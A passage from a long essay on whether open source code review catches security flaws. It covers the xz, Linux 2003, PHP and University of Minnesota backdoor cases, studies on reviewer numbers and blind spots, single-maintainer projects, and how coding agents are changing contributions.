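Corbet's position holds up because the two sides mostly address different parts of the many-eyes claim. People who call xz a success mean that a user noticed odd behaviour and traced its cause, which is true. The private warning came 33 days after the first bad release, compared with two years for Heartbleed.

The people who stress luck are mostly thinking about checks before acceptance and about outsiders who read published code, and both failed. Collin was the only person who could have objected before the release, and Freund started from a symptom instead of from the code. No one seems to have become suspicious from reading Jia Tan's earlier work either. The account's first known change to an open source project, in 2021, replaced a function in another library, libarchive, with one that programmers had long known to be less secure. According to an Ars Technica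 report that Schneier quotes, nobody noticed at the time.

It is harder to judge whether review deters attackers. The prospect of exposure did not stop this attempt, and because "Jia Tan" was only a name, the person or group behind it lost no reputation. But the attacker spent more than two years on a backdoor that may never have worked for them, which may discourage other attackers. Corbet suggested, while admitting it might be wishful thinking, that better security had made accidental flaws harder to find and so pushed attackers towards slow, risky schemes like this one.

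Luck probably determined when the xz backdoor was discovered, and the timing almost entirely determined the damage. If Freund hadn't investigated, somebody else quite likely would have, because a half-second delay on every login becomes conspicuous across thousands of servers. But that might have happened only after the code had reached stable distributions, and the attacker could have fixed the delay in the meantime, just as version 5.6.1 had already fixed the memory errors. We can't expect a backdoor that produces no symptoms to be caught the same way.

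### Other planted flaws

Reviewers and maintainers have done better against attackers who had not first earned their trust. In November 2003, somebody broke into a server and tried to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel. Hoepman and Jacobs cited the case as a success for openness. The kernel's developers kept their master copy in BitKeeper and a second copy in CVS for people who preferred that system. Every approved change carried a pointer to the record of its approval. According to Freedom to Tinker's *the linux backdoor attempt of 2003* (2013), Larry McVoy, whose company made BitKeeper, noticed a change in the CVS copy that had no such pointer and was not in the master copy.

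Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Back-Door Hack Attempt Discovered* credits the scripts that copied code from BitKeeper to CVS with detecting the change, which carried a well-known developer's name. The scripts probably raised the alarm and McVoy followed it up. Users who had copied the code since the previous day were told to refresh it, so the change seems to have lasted about a day. In *kernel.bkbits.net off the air*, McVoy (2003) wrote that he had shut the server down so that investigators could examine its disk.

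The malicious lines looked like harmless error checking, and an expert reading casually would have missed them, according to Freedom to Tinker. A comparison of two records caught the change, and developers needed skill in reading code only afterwards, to work out what it did. The attempt also had little chance of wide effect, and CNCF's *Linux Kernel CVS Repository Hack* rates its impact as low because the attacker had reached only a copy.

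PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, had a similar intrusion in March 2021. Somebody added two malicious changes to the code on the project's own server, under the names of two of its leading developers. Other developers spotted the first within hours while routinely reading new changes, and removed it. Neither change reached a release, and the project moved its main repository to GitHub. This time people caught the problem by reading, but the changes were fairly blatant, and the developers named on them could say they had not written them.

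In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested the kernel's reviewers by using two false names to send in patches that were meant to contain flaws. They published a paper that November. The affair became a scandal only in April 2021, when the university sent more poor patches and the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman asked colleagues to stop accepting its work. A board of senior kernel developers investigated, and its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021) examines all five patches sent under the false names.

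Reviewers rejected three of the five patches. One was a copy of an earlier bad patch, and the maintainers replied within about seven hours. A reviewer recognised another as wrong in under five hours and tried to teach the supposed beginner how to correct it. The maintainer took six days to reply to the third but found the error. The maintainers accepted a fourth patch, but it was valid because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break. The researchers described the fifth as an honest fix that they had accidentally sent under a false name, and the maintainers ignored it because they already knew the name was false. The board concluded that review had worked as intended.

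The Linux Technical Advisory Board was judging its own community, and Corbet had a small part in writing its report, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). But the university's computer science department confirmed the board's findings, apart from a missing email address, in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). The researchers also withdrew their paper.

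According to the same report, kernel developers also re-examined 435 older changes connected with the university, most of them bug fixes sent in good faith. They found 349 correct and 39 that they needed to revert or repair, including the valid patch sent under a false name. Other developers had already corrected another 25, and one author asked for the removal of an incorrect change. So about one in seven had been wrong when the kernel accepted it. These were not necessarily security flaws, but ordinary mistakes got through the same review that stopped the planted ones. One LWN reader argued that an attacker who never published a paper about their bad patches would probably never be caught. Reviewers rejected the three planted patches without any warning, which is evidence against this, but three clumsy patches from strangers are a small sample.

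InterBase is the strongest example of the benefit of opening closed code. Borland, which sold this database program, had built in a secret account that gave full access to any InterBase database from about 1994 on. Borland published the source code in 2000, and a programmer working with it found the account within months. A Slashdot reader brought up InterBase for this reason when the 2003 attempt to backdoor Linux became news. The account does not seem to have been an outsider's attack. It was written into the code in plain form, so anyone who read the right file could see it, but customers had used the closed product for about six years without learning of it.

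### Backdoors that nobody has found

We know only about planted code that somebody noticed, so a backdoor that caused no delays or errors and had a valid approval record would not be in any of these accounts. Schneier thought that xz was not the only attempt on important software, open or closed, and that similar operations had succeeded. Corbet noted that few people had tried to plant a backdoor of this kind in core open source projects, "at least, that we have detected". He added that an attacker with the resources for such an attempt was unlikely to depend on one package and one false identity.

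There is little evidence either way. Soon after xz, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, reported that it had intercepted a similar takeover attempt. Other attackers may have been copying the method, but Scott thought it more likely that analysts had begun to look for such attempts. If so, the number of known attempts depends partly on how hard people search, and a decade with no known attempts may only mean that nobody was looking.

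Viega pointed out that a good backdoor passes for a mistake, so some of the flaws that projects have fixed as accidents may also have been planted. A writer at Freedom to Tinker considered whether the US National Security Agency had planted the Debian fault of 2006 and concluded that it probably had not. The evidence in that case was unusually good, since the packager had discussed the change on a public mailing list beforehand. For most old flaws, the only evidence is a few altered lines and a name, which can be false, as it was with xz.

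We can't work out from the known cases what share of backdoors review catches. The 2003 attempt, the PHP intrusion and the Minnesota patches show that reviewers and record-keeping can stop outsiders, but they don't show how many insiders got through. The attackers behind xz and event-stream both became maintainers first, and nobody stopped their malicious code before its release.

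## Do studies find that more reviewers mean fewer security flaws?

Most studies don't find this. Several research teams have compared thousands of files in open source projects, and usually found that files changed or reviewed by more people were more likely to contain a known vulnerability. This is weaker evidence against code review than it seems, because risky code attracts more people. Experiments in which everyone reviews the same code tell us more about what reviewers notice, and the results depend heavily on whether reviewers are looking for security problems.

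### Counting people and flaws

Andrew Meneely tested Linus's law in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011), which studied three open source projects: the Linux kernel in one of Red Hat's operating systems, the PHP programming language, and the network traffic analyzer Wireshark. For each file, Meneely counted the people who had changed it in the 16 to 24 months before a release, then checked whether the project had fixed a vulnerability in that file in the years after the release.

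| Project | Files studied | Vulnerable files | Average developers per file (vulnerable / other) | Average changes per file (vulnerable / other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 10,454 | 284 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 14.2 / 4.0 |
| PHP | 776 | 44 | 6 / 1 | 18 / 2 |
| Wireshark | 2,541 | 67 | 6 / 3 | 13 / 4 |

Meneely concluded that files changed by six or more developers were more likely to be vulnerable. In Wireshark, which had only 19 developers, 13.7 percent of such files had a known vulnerability, compared with about 3 percent of all files. The contrast was sharpest in the kernel, where 44.4 percent of files changed by nine or more people were vulnerable, compared with 2.9 percent of the rest. But those figures imply that only about 60 files had so many developers, and those files included fewer than a tenth of the kernel's vulnerable files.

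Meneely's explanation was "too many cooks in the kitchen". When many people make scattered changes without coordinating, they may all skip a step because each assumes someone else did it. That is plausible, but the study counted people who had changed a file, not those who had reviewed it, and someone who edits one function may never look at the rest of the file.

Favato, Ishitani and colleagues (2019), in *Linus's Law*, also found more flaws in files with more developers in seven Java projects. In almost 100 Python projects, they found no relationship. They had to use the number of forks (copies of a project that people make on GitHub) as a stand-in for the number of developers, and they counted flaws with automated tools. Such tools flag many things that no attacker could use, so the result is only loosely connected to security.

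In 2014, Meneely and seven colleagues analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open source project behind Google's Chrome browser, according to a publications list from the Rochester Institute of Technology. Reviewers had missed all of these vulnerabilities, which were found after release. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. The researchers named two risk factors, reviewers' lack of security experience and their lack of familiarity with the people they worked with.

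### Why risky files attract more people

A patient who has seen five doctors is probably sicker than one who has seen a single doctor, but the doctors did not cause the illness. The severity of the illness affects both the number of doctors and the patient's chances of recovery. Statisticians call this effect of a third factor confounding.

The amount of work on a file is an obvious confounder in these studies. In Meneely's three projects, vulnerable files had two to six times as many developers as other files, but also three to nine times as many changes. Each change is another chance to make a mistake, and a file that needs many changes will be edited by many developers. Meneely and five colleagues later traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to the 124 commits that had introduced them over 17 years. On average, those commits changed more than twice as much code as others. A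 commit was also twice as likely to introduce a vulnerability when its author was new to that code, and a file with many developers has usually had many newcomers.

Code that reads web pages from strangers is also more exposed to attack than code that draws a toolbar, and a careful project will ask more people to check it. Adjusting for file size, as the Chromium study did, does not remove this difference in exposure.

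Another problem is that researchers can count only the vulnerabilities somebody has found, which is why Meneely called files with no known vulnerabilities "neutral" instead of safe. If outsiders read popular code closely and reported what they found, popular files would have more known vulnerabilities than neglected ones. Researchers would then record the popular files as less secure because the many-eyes claim was true of them.

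Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, avoided part of this problem by looking only at changes that contained a security flaw. In Chromium OS, the open source version of the operating system on Google's Chromebook laptops, they compared 516 reviews that caught a flaw with 374 that missed one. The number of reviewers made no significant difference to whether the flaw was caught. The odds ratio was 1.04, where 1 means no effect, and a difference that small could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.67).

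Other factors did matter. Reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when the change was spread over many directories. They were more likely to catch it when they took longer, when they had done much of the earlier reviewing of that file, or when the author presented the change as a bug fix. Developers who had done many reviews overall were less likely to catch it, and Paul and the others suggest tiredness or haste as possible reasons. Pairs of developers who had often reviewed each other's work did better, which fits the Chromium finding about familiarity. In xz, the same kind of familiarity gave Collin a reason to relax, but Jia Tan's flaw was deliberate rather than an honest mistake.

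Nobody assigned these reviewers at random, so the hardest changes may still have gone to the most people. To settle the question, a project would have to randomly assign one reviewer to some changes and three to others, which none of these researchers could arrange.

The evidence is more favourable on whether projects should have review at all. Thompson examined that question in a doctoral dissertation, *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (2017). According to Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Thompson and David Wagner studied more than 3,000 open source projects and concluded that code review reduces security bugs. Review does catch some flaws. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) examined 267,046 review requests in ten open source projects and identified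 413 vulnerable changes, or about one in 650.

These results are consistent, because going from no reviewer to one may help a lot, while going from three to four helps too little to measure in this kind of data.

### Open and closed software compared

Comparing open source with closed software may seem to avoid the problem of counting readers, since hardly anybody outside the company can read closed code. In *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, Schryen (2011) compared eight open and nine closed programs, including browsers, email programs, web servers, office software, operating systems and databases. Schryen used public vulnerability records up to January 2009 and checked by hand whether the vendor had fixed each vulnerability.

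On a severity scale from 0 to 10, the typical vulnerability scored 5.7 in the open programs and 6.8 in the closed ones. Highly severe vulnerabilities typically made up 30 percent of the total in open programs and 46 percent in closed ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close (p = 0.06). Open source vendors had typically left 17.6 percent of published vulnerabilities unfixed, against 30.4 percent for closed source vendors. The vendors' priorities seemed to matter more than openness. Microsoft, for example, had left only 4 percent of the flaws in Office 2003 unfixed but 66 percent of those in Internet Explorer 7.

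Schryen concluded that the style of development was not the main influence on security. I would be more cautious, because with 17 programs only a large difference could have reached statistical significance, and all three of these gaps favoured open source. The comparison does rule out a dramatic advantage, so publishing source code does not guarantee security.

The raw number of published vulnerabilities doesn't show whether more reviewers mean fewer flaws, because it depends on both how many flaws a program has and how hard people look for them. Firefox 2 had 167 published vulnerabilities and Internet Explorer 7 had 74. Firefox may have had more flaws, or more people may have been searching it.

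Schryen's data on timing are more useful. In 12 of the 17 programs, the number of published vulnerabilities rose in a roughly straight line over the years. The data covered particular versions, such as Debian 3.1, so we would expect the line to flatten if readers were gradually leaving fewer flaws to find. It generally didn't, in open or closed programs. People may have searched harder over time, which would hide some flattening, but no program showed signs of running out of flaws.

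There are few figures for how long security flaws survive. Schryen cites a study of the operating system OpenBSD by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, who found that the flaws already in its code when their study period began had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. The figure is a minimum partly because it leaves out any flaws that nobody had found by the end of the study. OpenBSD's developers are unusually concerned with security, so neglect does not explain these lifetimes. Heartbleed's two years was not especially long by comparison.

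### What reviewers catch when they all see the same code

In an experiment, the researchers can choose the code and know where at least some of the flaws are, so risky files can't attract extra reviewers. Experiments are also useful because finding vulnerabilities differs from finding ordinary bugs. In 2015 Felivel Camilo, Meneely and Meiyappan Nagappan compared 374,686 bugs with 703 vulnerabilities in Chromium and found only a weak connection between them. Relative to their size, the files with the most bugs were not the ones with the most vulnerabilities, so Raymond's evidence about crashes doesn't apply to security.

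In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common kinds. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better. People who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of them may have been quicker to call something a flaw.

The many-eyes claim is about what a crowd finds together, so this does not refute it. If each of the 30 missed different flaws, the group might still have found all of them. That depends on whether people tend to miss the same flaws.

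Braz and colleagues tested this more directly in their 2021 experiment, in which 146 people, most of them software professionals, reviewed code for managing employees' holidays. The code failed to check user input in one of two ways. Eighty people got a version with an SQL injection, a textbook example of this mistake in which a program pastes a user's text straight into a database command, and 52 of them (65 percent) found it. The other 66 got a version that accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which a dishonest employee could exploit. Only 14 of them (21 percent) noticed.

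The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection, and another 7 found the unchecked number. But 45 of the 66 still had not found the unchecked number, even though they knew the code had a vulnerability and had fewer than 150 lines to search. Some of them had mistaken an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability.

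In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested ways to help reviewers find security flaws. They gave 150 people 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws. It wrote users' passwords into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. The researchers asked 33 people simply to review the code and the other 117 to look for security problems. They also gave 76 of the 117 a checklist.

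| Group | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review (33 people) | 3% | 21% |
| Asked to look for security problems, no checklist (41 people) | 46% | 61% |

Braz and colleagues write in their abstract that the instruction made detection eight times more probable, but their results section shows that this figure is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the ordinary group, 8 people found at least one flaw and 25 found none. Among those asked to look for security problems, 84 found at least one and 33 found none. The odds therefore rose about eightfold, from 8:25 to 84:33, while the probability rose threefold, from 24 percent to 72 percent. That is still a very large effect for one added instruction.

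The checklists made no significant difference. One had 22 items, and the other had seven that the researchers had tailored to this code, including the flaws it contained. Some people read the checklist only after they had finished, and others did not know that MD5 was unsafe, so a reminder to check the method could not help them.

The only person in the ordinary group who noticed the password in the log worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. Nine others said they had been concentrating on something else. One person who missed the MD5 flaw assumed "there would be some separate security assessment", much as Mailman's users each assumed that somebody else had audited the program.

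The effect may be smaller in practice. The participants were volunteers doing a single short task, and more than two thirds of the people who opened the experiment never finished it. Reviewers told to look for security problems may also guess that there are some to find. A maintainer who hears the same instruction before every review may soon stop noticing it. Still, reviewers rarely seem to think about security without being told to. Braz and colleagues cite a study of Chromium in which only about 1 percent of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

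### What each extra reviewer can add

There is a simple formula behind the intuition that more reviewers must be better. Let *p* be the chance that one reviewer finds a particular flaw. The chance that this reviewer misses it is 1 − *p*. If *n* reviewers work independently and are equally good, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one finds it is whatever remains:

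1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In an invented example where each reviewer independently has a 20 percent chance of finding any given flaw, five reviewers would together find 67 percent of the flaws, and ten would find 89 percent. Raymond's argument about many people searching different paths at once relies on this effect, in which enough mediocre reviewers together find most of the flaws.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that reviewers find flaws independently. Suppose 30 percent of flaws are invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because they all learned to program in the same way and none has come across that kind of attack. Each reviewer still finds 20 percent of all flaws, but those finds now all come from the visible 70 percent, so the chance that a reviewer finds any given visible flaw is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29 percent. We then apply the formula to the visible flaws, using 29 percent,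 and multiply the result by 0.7.

| Reviewers | All flaws visible | 30% of flaws invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 34% |
| 5 | 67% | 57% |
| 10 | 89% | 68% |
| 20 | 99% | just under 70% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact values. With one or two reviewers, the two situations are hard to tell apart. With ten, the difference is large, and in the second situation no number of reviewers can get past 70 percent. At that limit, a project gains nothing from another reviewer of the same kind and needs a person or tool that can find flaws the others can't.

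We don't know what share of flaws in real projects is invisible to reviewers. In the 2021 experiment, 14 people found the unchecked number unprompted, so it was hard to see but not invisible. If ten reviewers each had the same 21 percent chance of finding it and worked independently, at least one would find it about nine times out of ten.

The Chromium OS reviews contain better evidence of shared blind spots. Reviewers there caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, and 71 of 75 failures to release a resource after use. But they caught only 9 of 81 flaws caused by unchecked input, and 3 of 65 in which the program kept using a resource it had already released. They caught none of the 13 flaws in which a program failed to verify that data was genuine. Paul and colleagues think reviewers do well when they can see the problem in a few lines, and badly when they would have to run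 the code or understand a large part of the program.

Those figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast. To find the flaws that reviewers had caught, the researchers searched review comments for 105 words, including "race" and "overflow" but not "validate", so they may have overlooked some cases where reviewers caught unchecked input. They also gathered the caught and missed flaws separately, so 72 missed out of 81 is not the true rate at which reviewers miss such flaws. But gaps this wide between types of flaw are unlikely to come entirely from the choice of search words.

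Reviewers may also influence each other. On a public pull request, a later reviewer can see that two respected colleagues have already approved the change, and may read it less carefully. The formula doesn't account for this. Similar doubts apply to AI reviewers, since copies of the same model may well miss the same flaws.

The formula can also estimate roughly how many ordinary reviewers it takes to match one who was asked to look for security problems. In the 2022 experiment, 3 percent of people doing an ordinary review noticed the password in the log, compared with 46 percent of those asked to look for security problems. Matching one reviewer from the second group would take about twenty ordinary reviewers, even if they worked independently. For the MD5 flaw it would take about four. The figure of twenty is uncertain because the 3 percent was a single person. But few projects could find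 even four reviewers for every change, and asking the one they have to think about security takes almost no effort.

### How much code gets a second reader

If nobody reviews the code, *n* is zero and review can't catch anything. Imtiaz and Williams found that every sampled update was fully reviewed in only 9.0 percent of popular packages. In 949 of the 3,200 packages they could check, or about 30 percent, none of the sampled updates contained any reviewed code. In the typical update, a second person had reviewed about 27 percent of the changed code.

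Every studied update had full review in 20.8 percent of the packages on PyPI, 11.9 percent on Crates.io (for Rust), 3.4 percent on RubyGems (for Ruby) and 0.5 percent on npm. The npm figure is probably too low because many npm packages contain JavaScript that a program generated from other source files, and the researchers could not trace those lines back to a review.

Updates tended to have either very high or very low coverage. The researchers think this is because, in packages with low coverage, a small group of maintainers reviews outsiders' changes but not its own. This is a sensible use of limited time, since maintainers have the most reason to distrust outsiders. But it also means that the people with the most power over a package often get the least scrutiny. In both event-stream and xz, one of those people was an attacker who added malicious code.

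Imtiaz and Williams counted a change as reviewed if one account had written it and another had merged it, even if the second person had not read it. This test also missed some reviews, as 7 of the 96 maintainers who answered a survey about the results pointed out. The data end in December 2021, before coding agents were in common use.

Only 12.5 percent of those 96 maintainers said they always required review for new contributions, while 28.2 percent required it rarely or never. Eight objected to the exercise because, as their package's only maintainer, they had nobody else to review their changes.

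## How common are one-person projects, and how far have agents spread?

Most open source projects seem to have a single maintainer, and this was already so before coding agents became common. In August 2025 the security specialist Josh Bressers, on the blog Open Source Security, responded to a news story about the US Defense Department's reported use of a utility by one Russian developer. Bressers argued that the developer's country didn't matter, because almost all open source projects have just one maintainer. He cited ecosyste.ms, a catalogue that then listed 11.8 million open source projects. About 7 million of them had one maintainer, and another 4 million had no maintainer data. Among projects with data, roughly nine in ten had a single maintainer.

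Most of those 7 million are probably small and little used, but many popular projects also have a single maintainer, though Bressers had expected them to have more people. In npm, which had the richest data, about 13,000 packages had more than a million downloads that month, and about half of them had one maintainer. The balance changed only at a billion downloads a month, where one package out of ten had a single maintainer. Bressers found the same pattern in other registries.

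### What a maintainer count misses

A registry lists the accounts that may publish a package. These often belong to the people who write and check the code, but not always. A team of five may give only one member the right to publish, so the registry shows one maintainer. Another package may list three people, two of whom stopped working on it years ago. xz had two maintainers when it shipped with a backdoor, and one of them was the attacker.

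The count also treats each package as a separate project, though one project may publish dozens of packages and one person may maintain many. Bressers found about 900,000 people behind npm's 4 million single-maintainer packages, an average of more than four each. If one of them quits or loses an account, several packages can be affected.

A project's revision history is a better guide to who does the work. *Humanity in Open Source* (James Garbutt, 2026) gives the example of changesets, a JavaScript release tool that one person maintained almost alone between 2021 and 2024. A third version had been planned since about 2021 but made little progress. In late 2024 two other people started contributing and stayed, and it was released. All three are now the main maintainers.

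A lone maintainer can still review what outsiders send in, but nobody else reviews the maintainer's own changes.

### How researchers find agents

Agents are harder to count than maintainers, because a developer can use one without leaving any public sign of it. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million repositories. They used three snapshots, from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026, and looked for four kinds of trace. These are examples from the earliest snapshot:

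| Trace | Example | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| The agent commits under its own account | OpenHands | 7,972 commits |
| The commit message names the agent | Replit | 385,668 commits |
| The developer's name carries a tag such as "(aider)" | Aider | 25,215 commits by 355 developers |
| The project contains a settings file for the agent | GitHub Copilot | 92,276 projects |

Searching for only one of these traces can miss most of an agent's commits. In the October 2025 snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits with some sign of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A search for commits by the agent's own account found 28,154 of them, or 3.3 percent. Nearly all the others listed the developer as the author, and a line in the commit message credited Claude as co-author or marked the change as generated by Claude Code. An agent that runs on a developer's computer normally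 commits in that developer's name. In the April 2026 snapshot, the same search found 4.0 percent.

The larger figure also contains errors. Khosravani and Mockus checked a sample of 80 October commits, from several agents, that they had identified by message, and 75 percent were genuine. If a quarter of the Claude Code commits were also false matches, the account search would still have found less than 5 percent of the real ones. But many developers leave no mention of the agent in the message, so the true total could be much higher.

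Counting pull requests gives different results again. One dataset of pull requests by agents contained 814,522 from OpenAI's Codex, but World of Code contained only 843 recognisable Codex commits. Projects often combine all the commits in a Codex pull request into one when they accept it, which removes the agent's name from the history. Claude Code showed the reverse pattern, with many commits but only 5,137 pull requests. A survey of pull requests alone missed 79 percent of the projects where commits showed that Claude Code had been used.

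Between December 2025 and April 2026, 315,426 projects had at least one commit that Khosravani and Mockus could attribute to an agent. That is fewer than one in 500 of the repositories in the archive, but the archive includes huge numbers that nobody has touched for years. Within the projects with agent commits, the share of commits with an agent's trace rose from 1.6 percent in December to 6.7 percent in March, excluding routine bots.

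Studies of more active projects find much wider use. In *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), Romain Robbes and colleagues examined more than 120,000 repositories and estimated that between 22.20 and 28.66 percent used coding agents in February 2026. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), the Robbes group also measured commit size. The median commit with AI help had three times as many lines as the median human commit, and commits of 500 lines or more were twice as common among those with AI help. The real gap is probably wider, because the researchers counted any agent commit they failed to recognise as human.

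### New projects and old ones

Khosravani and Mockus also looked at when projects adopt agents. In a random sample of 100 projects with a Copilot settings file, they measured the time from the first commit to the addition of that file. The projects fell into two groups. Some, which they call "born-with-AI", had the file within six days. Others added it after years or decades of ordinary development, about 24 years in the case of Microsoft's .NET runtime.

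Khosravani and Mockus could date 28 projects that used OpenHands, and 19 of them had begun using it within 30 days of starting. The samples are small and cover only two agents, and a settings file shows only that somebody set the agent up. Still, the timing matters for review, because a project like .NET already had people and habits for checking changes when the agent arrived, while a project that starts with an agent may never have had a second human reader, and its owner may not miss one. Khosravani and Mockus did not count the people in each project, so their data can't show how many of the new ones belong to a single person.

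### Fewer openings for newcomers

Lone maintainers have traditionally found help among strangers who send in a fix and later return with another. *Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) examines what happens to these contributors when projects adopt agents, using data from 11,097 GitHub repositories between January 2023 and May 2026. Projects adopted agents at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in each group of adopters with changes in projects that had not adopted agents at that point. This helps separate the effect of agents from broader changes in open source.

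Newcomers' share of participation fell by 3.7 percentage points immediately after adoption and stayed lower for as long as the researchers followed the projects. The number of human contributors did not change significantly, but a maintainer with limited time has more to look at before reaching the newcomers.

*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) points slightly the other way. In its main group of projects, participation broadened a little after AI tools arrived, but this did not hold consistently across groups, and communication and review stayed concentrated among a few people. Together, the two studies don't support the idea that agents drive human contributors away in general. Their results are averages, which hide a lot of variation between projects.

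The trend in popular projects looks worse for one-time contributors. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared what happened in 294 widely used repositories with projections of how each measure would have developed without a break in 2025. Pull requests increased, and projects accepted a smaller share of them. For one-time contributors, the share accepted was 18.18 percent below the projection. Attributing everything unusual about 2025 to AI, as this method does, is a strong assumption, but maintainers and mentors described the same thing in discussions the researchers read.

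Garbutt, who helps maintain several JavaScript projects, reports that Astro, a tool for building websites, received 1,314 pull requests in all of 2025 and 1,871 in the first half of 2026. SvelteKit went from 882 to 1,203 over the same periods. The number of issues (written bug reports or requests) grew much more slowly in both projects. Garbutt thinks this is to be expected when agents start by sending code instead of describing a problem. In Garbutt's experience, new maintainers have become very rare, and many projects "now start with one person and stay that way".

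Garbutt also describes an exception, npmx, where 224 people opened pull requests in the first 40 days and humans did most of the work. People will still contribute to a project they care about, but a lone maintainer can't count on it.

### Why projects restrict outside changes

On 5 June 2026 Ladybird, a web browser that a non-commercial team is building from scratch, stopped accepting pull requests from the public. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, Andreas Kling (2026) announced that only maintainers would introduce changes, that the project would close all open public pull requests, and that people should not send patches by email or in comments instead. The source code remains public, and the team still wants bug reports, test results and security reports.

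Kling's main reason was trust. A substantial patch used to take substantial effort, which maintainers could treat as a sign of good faith. AI tools have made such patches easy to produce, so maintainers can no longer infer much from a patch about the person who sent it. A browser also runs untrusted code from the internet, and Kling pointed out that patient attackers had already earned maintainers' trust in order to abuse it. Jia Tan did this with xz, and could have built up the same record much faster with an agent.

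Kling wrote that Ladybird's developers use AI tools every day, and that it doesn't matter who or what typed the code as long as the person who introduces it takes responsibility for it.

Other projects still accept outside contributions but have changed the terms. ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript for mistakes, used to pay outsiders for useful contributions. It paid out $51,180 between 2022 and 2025, nearly half of it in 2025. ESLint ended the payments in November 2026 because AI-generated pull requests had come to dominate the project and the team was tired of working out which ones people had written (*Retiring the contributor pool*, 2026). Asking contributors to disclose AI use had not worked because only some did. Outsiders had also begun to accuse each other of using AI. ESLint still takes pull requests, but it considers AI-generated ones only if the team has already accepted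 the underlying issue.

Toomore Chiang's *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (2026) reviews several projects' decisions, including curl's decision to stop paying for security reports. The curl software transfers data over networks and runs on billions of devices. Its bug bounty had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since April 2019 and paid out more than $100,000. In the early years more than 15 percent of reports were real, but from 2025 fewer than 5 percent were, and curl ended the payments in January 2026 to remove the incentive to make reports up. Pull requests were less of a problem, Chiang explains, because a change has to pass 200 automated jobs before anybody at curl spends time on it.

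The flood of bad reports did not last. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, later wrote on daniel.haxx.se that since about March 2026 the problem had become "high quality chaos". Better reports are more useful, but somebody still has to read them.

GitHub has added these restrictions this year. In February GitHub (2026) let projects turn pull requests off or limit them to collaborators, the people with the right to change the code. In June GitHub (2026) added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once, and Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) describes a similar option for issues. An August update, GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026), extended the cap to all of an organisation's projects together. GitHub says in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that it made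 these changes because anybody can now produce a pull request in seconds, while a person needs as long as ever to review it. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests on GitHub in January 2023, and now merge more than 90 million a month.

Outright bans are less common than these examples might suggest. Chiang cites a website that tracks the AI policies of popular projects. Of the 221 it listed on 20 November 2026, only 24 banned AI-generated contributions, and most of the rest accepted them on conditions such as disclosure or human review. Chiang argues that limits on outsiders reduce poor submissions but do little about trust, because the worst attacks have come from accounts that projects already trusted. Since October, GitHub can exempt people from the cap once their account is old enough or they have had enough changes merged, and Jia Tan would soon have qualified for that exemption.

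Some maintainers prioritize which changes they review without changing any settings. Andrew Lamb, who helps run the database engine Apache DataFusion, describes this approach in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026). Lamb used to give newcomers priority because the project needed more people to write code. Now there is far more code than anybody can review, and some contributors have sent more than ten pull requests in one day. Lamb plans to look first at changes from actual users of the software, earlier contributors, people whose work another contributor has approved, and established accounts. Lamb admits that this makes it harder for newcomers to build the record that would get them noticed, but expects motivated people to manage.

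Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the Ghostty terminal program, expects that large open source projects "will close contributions completely", according to Latent Space. The drawing tool tldraw already has such a policy. Its creator, Steve Ruiz, argues that there is less reason for an outsider to write the code if the issue is well described and an agent can write it.

Ruiz is probably right about the code. But outsiders who wanted to add a feature had to read some of the project first, and Kenlon counted them among the people who make Linus's law work. A project closed to outside contributions can still publish all its code, and security researchers can still examine it, but it loses readers who had a practical reason to learn how the code works. Those readers were also its most likely future maintainers.

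### Large projects with one person directing agents

The best-documented example of one person doing a team's work with agents is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes moving its 535,496 lines of code from the Zig language to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. Sumner started on 3 May 2026 and merged the result 11 days later, after 6,778 commits. At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others checking that code for faults. Sumner spent most of the time watching their output and changing the instructions when something went wrong.

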